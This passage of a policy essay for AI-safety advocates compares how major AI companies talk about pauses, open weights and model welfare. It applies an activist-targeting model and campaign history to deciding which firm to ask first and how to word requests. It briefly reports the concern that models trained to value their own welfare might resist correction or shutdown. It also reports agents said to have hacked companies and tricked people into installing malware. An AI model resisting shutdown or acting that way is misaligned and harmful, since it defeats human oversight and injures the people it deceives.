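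The reviewers also told Google DeepMind to align its public policy positions with its leaders' statements on safety. Hassabis has asked for outside testing that could become compulsory, so an advocate can compare his July text with what Google's lobbyists tell legislators about a particular bill.

### What the three would need before pausing

All three companies have expressed some support for a pause, on conditions that make one unlikely.

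In a June 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also required "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions. OpenAI left slowing down to the international body that Altman and Pachocki wanted, which does not exist. Hassabis's remark at Davos applied only if every other major developer joined.

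The Future of Life Institute observes that none of the companies offered to move first, and that none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Amodei's November essay adds a difficulty for Anthropic in particular. If its chief executive considers a pause infeasible, its June statement is a promise whose condition he does not expect anyone to meet. (He may have meant a general halt in November, whereas the June essay concerned a temporary and verified one. The two positions would then be consistent, but an advocate should ask.)

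An advocate could modestly ask each company to fill these gaps by naming the rivals whose participation it would need, the evidence it would accept and the person who would judge that evidence. A company can do this without slowing down. If all three did so, outsiders could see whether their conditions were compatible. The advocate would also learn something if a company declined to specify terms for a pause it says it supports.

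### Meta, Mistral and the case for open weights

Much of the industry sees the main danger differently. On July 24 Huang argued that models with *open weights*, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines, give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. He persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter of support. Nvidia does not compete with the main developers for chatbot users, but it sells the chips needed to run models, so it gains when more organizations run their own. However, no company can monitor or recall a model once others have its weights. Amodei instead wanted mandatory testing and tighter controls on chip exports, though he did not ask for a ban on open weights.

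On July 28, Zuckerberg made a more political case, presenting "personal superintelligence", available to nearly everyone, as protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI. He had already become more cautious about releasing model weights. In 2024 he argued that open models were inherently safer because more people could inspect them, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. An advocate at Meta can build on that caution, for example by asking which test results would lead the company to withhold a model's weights.

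Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so the usual warning against relying on one executive applies less there than elsewhere. If he refuses a safety commitment, a sympathetic board member can do little to change that. The clearest gap between what Meta says and what it does is in how it treats its staff. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

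Mistral, the French developer, goes furthest in arguing for openness. When the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies in July 2026, Mistral told Axios that the method penalized open-source work and that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It said that a handful of companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk, and that open, independently scrutinized models are the check on it.

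The reply is a partly fair criticism of a grading system that rewards central control, and Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the reply does not explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey. Mistral had also committed in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the reviewers were still advising it to publish a full one, and they found that its leaders consistently played down frontier risks. A customer can add a filter to a model, but cannot easily find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Mistral could publish tests for such capabilities without becoming less open.

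The company is private and its founders still run it. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025, so ASML may be worth approaching too.

### xAI and Microsoft

Musk said he founded xAI to understand the universe, and he often says that an AI that seeks the truth will be safer than one trained to be agreeable. The company is now part of SpaceX, which he runs, so any safety commitment would need his consent. He has published less on regulation in 2026 than his rivals. He praised Hassabis's plan and, as Karpf notes, responded favorably to Amodei's September call for a slower pace.

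These brief endorsements contrast with conditions inside the company. In August 2025, xAI published a framework with numerical thresholds for a few risks, which is more exact than most. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. An advocate can praise the thresholds and ask xAI to state what it will do when a model exceeds them.

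Microsoft's leaders talk mostly about the businesses that build on its products. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, responded to Hassabis's plan by calling for a frontier ecosystem that "promotes innovation and choice". No founder or family controls the company, so a request has to satisfy Nadella and a conventional board. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, leads the development of Microsoft's own models.

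Outsiders have less evidence for comparing Microsoft's words with its conduct, because the Future of Life Institute does not grade the company. Nadella welcomed a body that might one day restrict access to dangerous models, and ten days later Microsoft signed Huang's letter supporting open models, which nobody can withdraw. A company can hold both views, but they could conflict if a tester found a serious danger in an open model, and an advocate could ask which Microsoft would put first.

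### Model welfare at Anthropic and Microsoft

Sometimes leaders disagree so completely that no wording will help. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which took effect on November 12. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. The ban is a precaution that does not restrict most users.

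Suleyman argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

If an advocate asked both companies to adopt a ban like Anthropic's, Anthropic would already have such a policy, but Suleyman at Microsoft would have to endorse something he considers a threat to human control. The advocate could avoid part of his objection by describing the ban as a rule about users' conduct that is not part of a model's training. He would still be suspicious of the ban's purpose.

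A different request has better prospects. Suleyman's argument depends on the claim that training a model to regard its own welfare as important makes it more likely to resist correction or shutdown. An advocate could ask both companies to run an experiment to test this claim and publish the result. Anthropic would want to know because it has taken the precaution, and Suleyman because he expects the precaution to do harm. But the advocate would have given up the ban at Microsoft, and should not report the study as a smaller version of the ban.

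### The Chinese developers

Chinese developers have published much less about what they want. Late in 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public policy from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud on existential risk, while Z.ai said it was working on a strategy. In 2026 the institute's reviewers criticized all three for leaving such risks to government guidance, which the reviewers called "complete passivity".

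The criticism depends partly on perspective. Chinese companies work under binding national laws and official technical standards, and a manager there may reasonably think the state has already made the decision. The institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation for this reason. It also credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendencies toward misaligned behavior. An advocate will probably get further by asking a Chinese company to publish what it already does under Chinese rules than by asking it to copy an American framework.

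Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, reached roughly frontier-level performance in July 2026, according to Axios. Its developer, Moonshot AI, was not among the nine companies the institute graded. A pause conditional on every major developer joining must now include companies that most Western advocates have never contacted.

### Which requests fit which company

The Future of Life Institute's panel warns against taking any of these statements as a guide to behavior. It found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages diverged from the company's commercial conduct and its stance on legislation, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for safety practice. Several of the panel's seven members were prominent critics of the industry, and the panel relied mostly on public documents. Even so, the finding is consistent with the examples above, and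 Anthropic's pace of development shows a similar gap at a company outside that list.

Leaders' statements are more useful for choosing what to ask a company and how to phrase it than for estimating whether the company will keep its word. The last column of the table is a judgment based on what each company's leaders have said and done, because few of these requests have a public record of being accepted or refused.

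| Firm | Self-image | Decision-maker | Requests likely to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Careful leader whose practices rivals copy | Amodei and the board; trust with power over board seats | Let embedded evaluators publish more; wait longer before using new models in research |
| OpenAI | Broad access to AI, with people in control | Altman; board that the nonprofit foundation appoints | Name the first capability limit; give public notice of changed principles |
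| Google DeepMind | Scientific laboratory | Pichai and Alphabet's board; Page and Brin hold most votes | Outside tests before release; name who can halt a release |
| Meta | Personal AI for everyone | Zuckerberg | State which test results would keep weights private |
| xAI | Search for truth | Musk | Tie existing numerical thresholds to release decisions |
| Microsoft | Platform for other businesses | Nadella and the board; Suleyman on its own models | Publish research on keeping models controllable |
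| Mistral | Open alternative to a few closed companies | Founders and major investors | Publish danger tests that customers can repeat |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Few public statements on extreme risks | Company leaders, within state rules | Publish practices already in place under Chinese law |

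## Which company to ask first, and how much to ask

Advocates rarely have the money to press every company at once. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron and Diermeier (2005) treat the choice of company and the size of the request as a single problem. They took many of their examples from the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group. RAN expected a campaign against a company to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. With an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million, it planned to run no more than three campaigns at a time.

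### A model of a campaign

In the model, one activist makes one firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which consists of a demand, a reward for meeting it and a threatened harm for refusing. The reward might be public praise, and the harm might be a boycott, bad press or trouble with recruiting.

- *x₀* is the firm's current practice, and *x_D* is the practice the activist demands.
- *r* is the reward and *h* the harm, both measured by their effect on the firm's profit.
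- *π(x)* is the firm's profit under practice *x*. It falls as *x* rises.
- *p* is the probability that the firm is responsive, meaning that it accepts any offer that leaves it at least as well off as refusing. With probability 1 − *p*, it refuses on principle.
- *v(x)* is the value of practice *x* to the activist, while *c(r)* and *g(h)* are the activist's costs of delivering the reward and the harm.

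A responsive firm accepts if:

- π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

The right-hand side is the firm's profit after the activist has punished it. A firm may therefore accept an offer and still end up worse off than if the activist had never approached it, which is why Baron and Diermeier compare a campaign to extortion. The activist chooses the offer that maximizes its expected payoff:

- p[v(x_D) − c(r)] + (1 − p)[v(x₀) − g(h)]

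The exact answers come from an example in which the activist's value and the firm's profit are linear in the amount of change x: v(x) = γx and π(x) = π̄ − ηx, where π̄ is a constant. Each unit of change is worth γ to the activist and costs the firm η. The activist's costs are c(r) = αr² for a reward r and g(h) = βh² for a harm h, so α and β measure how costly it is to reward and to harm this particular firm.

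The activist raises the demand until a responsive firm only just accepts, which happens when η(x_D − x₀) = r + h. Each unit of reward or threat therefore buys 1/η units of change. The activist pays for the reward only if the firm agrees, which is also the only case in which it gets the change, so the best reward does not depend on *p*. But it has to carry out the threat only if the firm refuses. When refusal is unlikely, even a large threat costs little on average. The solution is:

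- r = γ / (2ηα)
- h = pγ / [2ηβ(1 − p)]
- x_D − x₀ = γ[pα + (1 − p)β] / [2η²αβ(1 − p)]

The activist's expected gain, compared with doing nothing, is ½pγ(x_D − x₀).

Suppose the activist wants an AI company to add weeks of outside testing before each release. Let γ = 2 and η = α = β = 1, so each week costs the company one unit of profit. The activist then demands 1/(1 − *p*) weeks and gains *p*/(1 − *p*).

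| Chance the firm is responsive | Reward | Threat | Weeks demanded | Activist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

### The penalty for being receptive

In this example, the activist should start with the most receptive firm and request four times as much from it as from the least receptive one. A reputation for being receptive leaves a responsive firm worse off. If the activist puts the firm's chance of being responsive at *p* = 0.8, the firm gives up five weeks and receives a reward worth one, a net loss of four weeks. At *p* = 0.2, the same firm would lose only 0.25 weeks.

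Firms therefore have a reason to look stubborn. Baron and Diermeier suggest that a firm might fight shareholder resolutions, sue a regulator or back lobby groups that oppose regulation. Suppose half the firms in an industry are soft, with a *p* of 0.8, and half are hard, with a *p* of 0.2. If all the soft firms imitate the hard ones so well that the activist cannot tell them apart, the activist treats every firm as having a *p* of 0.5. A soft firm's loss falls from 4 to 1, not counting what it spends on the imitation, while a hard firm's loss rises from 0.25 to 1. The activist's average gain falls from 2.125 to 1. An advocate who publishes a ranking of which AI companies give in most easily may therefore encourage them to resist.

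The result assumes that *p* stays the same however much the activist asks for, provided the threat grows to match. Few groups that campaign on AI can increase a threat in that way. If the activist cannot threaten anything, the best demand in this example is one week at every value of *p*, and the expected gain equals *p*. An advocate without leverage should still go to the most receptive company first, but has no reason to ask it for more than the others.

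(The receptiveness score based on past responses is not a probability, so it cannot stand in for *p*.)

### How a smaller step can prevent a campaign

A firm that expects a campaign can change its practices before the activist asks. At *p* = 0.8, the campaign is worth 4 to the activist and each week of testing is worth 2, so two voluntary weeks are worth as much to the activist as a campaign for five, which might fail and would cost money either way. The firm loses 2 instead of 4. In general, the smallest step that satisfies the activist is *p*/2 times the demand, which is always less than half the demand. The firm would accept up to four weeks, so there is some room to bargain.

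The arrangement fails if the activist cannot promise to stop. In this example, a campaign gains the activist the same amount wherever the firm starts, so an activist who has just received two weeks of testing gains as much as before by demanding five more. The firm would then do seven weeks of testing and lose 6. A firm that foresees this does nothing until someone targets it.

A promise to stop also affects how hard a firm resists once a campaign has begun. In a version of the model where the firm can fight back, it always fights an activist who would raise the demand after winning. If the activist can credibly commit to the original demand, a responsive firm concedes at once. Because activists run many campaigns, they can build a reputation for keeping their word. But one group's promise doesn't bind other groups. Baron and Diermeier note that when Starbucks accommodated moderate groups,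 more radical ones targeted it.

Firms may also compete to avoid a campaign. If an activist can target only one of two similar firms, each has a reason to do a little more than the other. Baron and Diermeier expect this race to continue until each firm has conceded as much as it would lose from a campaign, which is four weeks at *p* = 0.8. They state that this is more than the activist would have demanded from a single firm, but their formulas give five weeks for a single firm. The two firms' combined total of eight weeks does exceed five. The race also requires another promise from the activist, to spare whichever firm has done more.

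An industry can avoid such a race by agreeing on a common standard. American timber companies set one up for forest management, and more than 90 percent of the industry's members took part. During RAN's campaign against banks, Citigroup and three other banks drew up the Equator Principles, voluntary guidelines for financing large projects. An AI company that promotes a joint pledge may have a similar motive, since a shared text makes it harder for advocates to play the signatories off against each other.

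### The Rainforest Action Network's targets

RAN wanted to end logging in old-growth forests, but the public had barely heard of timber companies such as Boise Cascade, so it targeted their customers. Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, decided that the demands matched its environmental policy and quickly agreed. Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer, took much longer to agree. According to Fortune's *The Mosquito In The Tent* (2004), RAN's volunteers picketed store openings, opposed new stores at zoning meetings, and obtained the access code to the stores' intercoms and used it to tell shoppers where the wood came from.

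After Home Depot gave in, RAN turned to its rival Lowe's and tailored its advertisements to women. RAN's cause appealed more to women than to men, its figures suggested that women usually decided how to remodel a home, and Lowe's catered to them with wider aisles and brighter lighting than Home Depot. Lowe's agreed before any of the advertisements ran. It had also just watched what happened to Home Depot, so its agreement is little evidence of how well the advertisements would have worked. Lowe's later needed its suppliers' cooperation to keep its promise, so its chief executive called Boise Cascade's and helped settle RAN's dispute with that company too.

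The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) began its campaign against banks with Citigroup, which had a large credit card business that RAN could damage. RAN wrote to the bank in April 2000, but two years later it was still meeting people with little authority, as Baron and Yurday (2004) recount in *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (B)*. Then Enron and other scandals hurt the bank's reputation, and RAN stepped up its attacks. In April 2003 it broadcast commercials in which film stars cut up their Citi cards. Citigroup offered to negotiate if RAN paused its attacks, and it published a new environmental policy in January 2004. RAN had chosen Citigroup before the scandals became public, so an estimate made in 2000 of how receptive the bank was would have been badly out of date by 2003.

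Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, then offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two banks on RAN's list, and urge them to make similar changes. RAN accepted. The offer fits the model, in which a firm that has conceded has higher costs than its rivals until they concede too. Bank of America gave in immediately, with guidelines that went further than Citigroup's, while JP Morgan Chase held out for a year. RAN habitually asked each new target in an industry to do more than the last, so the first to agree might get the best terms.

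The two sides also addressed the problem of promising to stop with a "no surprises" arrangement, under which RAN would warn Citigroup before criticizing it and Citigroup would warn RAN before departing from its own policies. In March 2011, however, RAN complained that Citigroup had raised $34 billion for the coal and oil industries in the previous year and was not upholding its promise, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database.

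RAN's choice of Ford is the closest parallel to choosing an AI company by its leader's views. RAN picked Ford even though General Motors had opposed action on climate change more strongly. Ford sold most of its cars under one prominent name, which made its reputation easier to damage. Other environmental groups were already pressing it, and its cars had the lowest average fuel economy of any American automaker. RAN also thought that Bill Ford, the chairman and chief executive, was sympathetic. He supported environmental causes, and the company had pledged to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 percent by 2005, although it later said it would miss that target.

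The demand was as large as the model would predict for a receptive firm. RAN wanted Ford's cars to average 50 miles per gallon by 2010 and the company to stop making internal combustion engines by 2020. It launched the campaign with another group, Global Exchange, in 2003, and in July 2005 they were still calling on Ford to phase out gasoline-only engines (The Auto Channel, 2005). The campaign later added General Motors and Toyota. Its organizers praised Toyota's record on fuel economy but told WardsAuto that they could not give the company "a free pass".

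Bill Ford was a sympathetic chairman, but he evidently could not make so expensive a change acceptable. Automakers were losing thousands of dollars on each hybrid they sold, according to Fortune, so the cost of conceding (η) was high whatever he believed. His views remained useful to critics. In 2018, other environmental groups singled out Ford Motor Company for supporting weaker emission rules. An organizer accused the company of "hypocrisy" because it promoted a green message (Szczesny, 2018, *US environmental groups slam Ford over clean fuel stance*).

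### Which firms activists target in practice

In the Fortune 500 sample of McDonnell and colleagues, resistant firms attracted the most campaigns. They received an average of 1.46 shareholder proposals and 0.22 boycotts a year, compared with 0.63 and 0.08 for receptive firms and 0.30 and 0.03 for neutral ones. If activists had followed the model, receptive firms would have attracted the most.

Size may be part of the explanation, because the resistant firms were also larger and received more press coverage. A change at a larger firm is worth more to an activist, and in the example the gain rises with the square of that value, γ. If a change at the resistant firm is worth twice as much, the gain at *p* = 0.2 rises from 0.25 to 1, the same as for an ordinary firm at *p* = 0.5. The change would have to be worth four times as much to match an ordinary firm at *p* = 0.8.

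A stubborn opponent can also be useful to an activist. Baron and Diermeier acknowledge that carrying out a threat may bring the activist publicity and donations, so the activist loses less by doing it than the formula assumes. They suggest that activists may have chosen Nike partly because combative companies tend to overreact. In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists are drawn to firms at both extremes and pay least attention to neutral ones. The worked example cannot produce that pattern unless the firms also differ in some other way, because the activist's gain rises steadily with *p*.

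*Examining the Conflicting Consequences of CEO Public Responses to Social Activist Challenges* (Neville, 2022) provides experimental evidence for the penalty. Participants played activists who wanted a fictitious company to stop drilling offshore, as *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Shubair, 2024) describes. They received either a defensive or a conciliatory public reply from the company's chief executive. The conciliatory reply made participants less willing to punish the company, but it also made the company seem a more attractive target for further challenges.

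Participants in an online experiment give up nothing by saying they would target a company, whereas a real group would have to drop another campaign to do so. Still, the result fits the model's explanation of why firms hide their willingness to compromise. Neville advises executives to accommodate activists quietly if they want to avoid attracting more of them. Outsiders cannot check a promise they don't know about, and rivals cannot copy it, which are drawbacks for any advocate tempted to accept a private promise.

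### How well the model fits AI companies

The AI industry resembles the model in some respects. It has a few leading companies that watch each other closely, so a concession by one could quickly change what the others are held accountable for. Some also have consumer brands that a public backlash can damage. After OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main AI supplier in early 2026, OpenAI went back to negotiate more safeguards because an earlier effort had failed to reassure the public, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

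The protests at Anthropic also look like a penalty for being receptive. The San Francisco march of March 2026 started at its offices, as Futurism reported. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that protesters gathered at its headquarters in November, on the day its shares began trading. But the share sale would have drawn attention to any company, and other marches have started elsewhere, such as the July march from OpenAI that Hunter (2026) covered in *Photos*.

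The November protests also show that a company with several sets of critics gains little from one group's promise to stop. Late that month Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). This is the kind of clear offer the model requires. But meeting one condition might not have satisfied the climate and community groups that had occupied the lobby of the company's New York office two weeks earlier. They were protesting against AI billionaires and the share sale itself, as Pak (2026) reported in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*.

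Rivalry is harder to fit into the model. When Baron and Diermeier analyze two potential targets, they assume the firms do not compete. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* extends the model and finds that the choice of target within an industry depends on how strongly the two firms' fortunes are linked. AI developers believe they could lose their position by delaying a few weeks, which makes η large for any company that delays alone. If η doubles from 1 to 2, the best demand on the most receptive firm falls from 5 weeks to 1.25 and the activist's gain falls from 4 to 1. The firm is then no better a target than one with a *p* of 0.5 that faces ordinary competition.

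Publishing test results puts a company at little disadvantage to its rivals, so it makes sense for an advocate to ask one company first and cite its agreement when asking the next. A longer delay before release puts whichever company goes first at a serious disadvantage, so the advocate should ask the main rivals together or ask each to commit only if the others do.

A conditional pause hardly fits the model. The firm gives up almost nothing until its rivals agree, so a responsive firm should accept without any reward or threat, but the activist also gains little until then. Hashim argues in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* that only governments working together can rein in the companies. If that is right, the order in which advocates approach companies matters much less for a pause than for disclosure.

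An advocate seeking more disclosure, such as letting outside evaluators publish more of what they find, could reasonably start with Anthropic. It has already given evaluators unusual access, and its leaders say they want rivals to copy its practices. The advocate could then take the agreed terms to OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ask each for slightly more, as RAN did with the banks. However, rivals may dismiss a concession from Anthropic as something it would have done anyway. Baron and Diermeier suggest that in an industry with several well-known brands, a first concession from another large firm can be worth more than a further one from a firm that concedes easily. After Anthropic agrees once, the advocate's next request should probably go to another company.

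## Wording a request for a particular company

An advocate asking a company for a safety commitment can tailor parts of the request without weakening it. The justification can draw on what the company's leaders already believe. The scope can start small, with one model or one kind of risk. The first step can be something the company is nearly ready to do, with a deadline that suits its schedule.

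The rest of the request should stay the same for every company: the deadline, who will check, and the final action, described so that an outsider can tell whether the company has taken it. If Google promises an audit by June and Meta promises to "explore" one, nobody can compare the two afterward, and Google can fairly complain that it faces a stricter standard. Starting with a small scope is safe only if the request also sets a date for reaching the full scope.

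Animal welfare campaigners learned from food companies how much the wording of a commitment matters. A company will readily announce that it is committed to animal welfare and will strive to give its animals happy, healthy lives, because nobody can prove that it failed to strive. It is much more reluctant to promise to meet the cage-free guidelines of United Egg Producers, an American industry group, because an inspector can find that a farm has broken them and the company may then be liable.

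AI advocates often have no such guidelines to cite, so a request for an outside audit has to specify what the auditor examines, who may do the audit and which models it covers. Animal welfare groups had a similar problem when they wanted companies to use slower-growing chickens before anyone knew which breeds were best. They got companies to promise that by 2024 they would use whatever breeds the certifier Global Animal Partnership approved after research at the University of Guelph. An AI company could likewise promise to run whichever tests a named outside body approves, though it would need to trust that body a good deal.

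### Senator Warner's letters

On August 16, 2023, less than four weeks after seven companies signed the White House commitments, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to thirteen AI companies, using two templates (Warner, 2023). He thanked the seven signatories and encouraged them to extend all their commitments to their less capable models. He also wanted them to add protections against abuses such as non-consensual intimate images, social scoring and help with biological or chemical weapons.

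The other six companies were Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral, Scale AI and Stability AI. Warner asked them whether they were talking to the administration about joining, whether they already did what the commitments required, whether they were willing to make the commitments, whether they would go further, and what else the commitments should include.

Warner therefore tailored the letters almost entirely to whether the company had signed. He raised open-source models with Anthropic in the same words as with Meta, the best-known American advocate of releasing them. This made the letters fair and easy to write, but the requests to the signatories were vague. He asked them to "adopt development practices" that prevent abuse, without setting a date or naming anyone to check. His questions to the other six were better, because a company that answers "no" to a direct question leaves a record,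 but he set no deadline for the answers.

Scale AI, Stability AI and Apple later signed the White House commitments, while the other three never did. The White House was recruiting companies at the same time, so the letters may have made no difference.

In a statement of September 3, 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three states' frontier AI laws instead appealed to all the frontier labs as a group (New York State Assembly, 2026). They cited reports of AI agents that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. A recent incident is a useful justification when an advocate has no time to tailor a request, since every company has to take it seriously.

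### Matching the argument to the listener's values

In *moral reframing*, a speaker defends a position by appealing to values that its opponents hold. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Stanford published six studies of it in 2015, first testing whether people do it without being told to. They asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered successful writers a chance at a $50 bonus. Only 8 appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, such as loyalty and respect for authority, and 32 contradicted those values. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, only 7 appealed to liberal values.

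The researchers then tested whether reframed arguments work better than the usual ones. Participants read a short article and gave their views on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Position | Sample | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Extra support from the target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Affordable Care Act | 258 | Health care is a right | Uninsured people spread disease | 0.38 (conservatives) |
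| Keep military spending high | 306 | The military unites the nation | The military helps poor people advance | 0.52 (liberals) |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 261 | All citizens deserve equal treatment | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | 0.58 (conservatives) |

These are large differences for an article of about 300 words, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first estimate runs from 0.03 to 0.72. The "conservatives" in that study were also fairly moderate. The figure describes someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, or about 4.7 on a seven-point scale where 4 means moderate. In the marriage study, a comparison group read about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the reframed article scored 0.52 points higher than that group on support for same-sex marriage, so the article persuaded people rather than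 merely avoiding annoying them.

Later work mostly supports the idea. *Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates* (Mernyk, Voelkel and Willer, 2022) reports two experiments with 4,138 people in total, including one on a national probability sample with an analysis planned in advance. A fictional progressive candidate won more support when he presented his economic platform in terms of values such as patriotism.

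Guessing what someone values is risky. In three experiments on climate messages, with 3,455 people, most liberals and conservatives shared the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly increased concern about the climate and support for climate policy, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives.

None of these experiments involved executives. Participants gave their opinions a few minutes after reading an article, and agreeing had no consequences for them, whereas an executive considers a request with lawyers and colleagues and may delay a product by agreeing. The experiments give some reason to think that a well-chosen argument will be considered more fairly, but they cannot show that it will change a company's decision.

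An advocate writing to a chief executive has less need to guess what the reader values, because the leaders of most large AI companies have published long accounts of their values. These leaders also know each other, and their staff may compare letters, so an advocate should use only justifications that would still be credible if the letters were compared. The advocate can tell one company that an audit would set an example and another that it would reassure customers, if both are true, but should not tell each company that it alone is being asked to lead.

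Some psychologists have suggested that moral arguments can turn a practical question into a matter of conviction, which would make compromise harder. An argument about cost or legal risk may therefore be more persuasive than one about values when the request is about who may see test results.

### Quoting leaders back to themselves

Advocates often skip the question of values and cite what a leader has already said. Denys Sheremet, who joined the 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, told Waite that Demis Hassabis had said the technology might kill everyone. "I think it's important," he added, "that if you say something like that, your actions match." (In 2023 Hassabis had signed an open letter saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.)

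Leaders find it awkward to reject a request that quotes their own words, but only if the quotation is exact. The organizers of the 2026 marches cited OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a lab that is closer to artificial general intelligence. They left out the condition that the lab must be a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", so OpenAI could dismiss the argument by saying that no rival qualifies.

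Accusing a company of contradicting its own statement can backfire, even if the accusation is accurate, because the company can simply withdraw the statement. Sam Altman has reserved the right to revise OpenAI's principles, so a campaigner who proves that OpenAI has broken one may only prompt the company to revise it sooner. An advocate should therefore ask for a specific action and quote the old statement as a reason for it, rather than ask the company to follow the statement.

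An accusation also probably does the most harm when a company has recently conceded something, and the least when it has gone backward. Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, uses the restaurant chain Popeyes as an example of a company that has just improved. He argues that if activists respond by demanding more, the company will conclude that they will punish it "even if you make progress", though he accepts that the criticism may still be justified. This is a campaigner's judgment, and nobody has measured the effect in AI companies, but it fits Baron and Diermeier's model, in which companies are penalized for being receptive.

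### The AI Safety Index's advice to five companies

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment grades every company on the same 37 indicators but gives each its own recommendations, showing how a single standard can produce different requests.

| Company | Main recommendations | Findings behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restore its promise to pause; use numerical thresholds; give prevention as much weight as detection; strengthen safeguards on military use | The most detailed framework, but with a weaker promise to pause than before |
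| OpenAI | End leaders' power to override the safety group; let outsiders enforce measurable thresholds; assess risks before wide internal use; align lobbying with commitments | Outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Name who decides; appoint an executive risk officer; get an independent audit; use measurable thresholds; restore its promise to pause; align lobbying with commitments | No formal audit, and little cooperation on policy |
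| Meta | Protect whistleblowers; use measurable thresholds; set up audits of its framework | Undisclosed thresholds and suppression of dissent |
| xAI | Build a safety team; test for more dangers, including automated AI research; tie thresholds to release decisions | Large gaps in testing and no oversight body |

The requests differ partly because the companies have reached different stages. xAI received a D for its framework and needs a team before it is useful to debate how that team should work. Anthropic received a B−, so its reviewers could raise finer points, such as its reliance on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". Four of the five companies received much the same advice about measurable thresholds, but xAI already had some numbers, so the reviewers asked it to act on them.

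Other differences are harder to defend. All of these companies except xAI had weakened or dropped promises to pause, but only the main recommendations for Anthropic and Google DeepMind include reversing that change. OpenAI and Meta could reasonably conclude that their changes matter less. Each list has only three or four items, so more urgent problems may have taken this one's place.

OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and also the only one given a main recommendation to assess risks before that use. Its rivals may have the same problem but avoided the recommendation because they didn't disclose this information. An advocate could correct for this by asking all five companies for the missing information before asking any of them to change.

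The recommendations also lack dates, and most do not name anyone to check them. An outsider could easily see whether Google DeepMind had appointed a risk officer, but not whether Anthropic took prevention as seriously as detection. OpenAI could comply with the recommendation to "align public-policy positions with stated safety commitments" by weakening the commitments. An advocate could instead ask OpenAI to support a named bill in writing before the committee votes on it.

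### "Stop if everyone else stops"

Michaël Trazzi designed his request to Google DeepMind so that Hassabis might accept it. He told Waite that he hoped for agreement "in the next couple of weeks", and later posted that a close colleague had passed his open letter on. According to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind*, he believed a pause would follow "if enough of those leaders say it publicly".

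Different versions of his demand circulated. Under the version in his letter, DeepMind would halt development if the other major companies "were to do the same". Under the version he gave when he announced the strike, it would halt if they *agreed* to do so. The Hans India reported a demand that DeepMind not *release* new frontier models if others agreed to pause, which would let it keep building them in private. A company could accept one of these versions and reject the others.

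At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied. He said he had long hoped that an international scientific effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would take the final steps toward artificial general intelligence. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his answer at length from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

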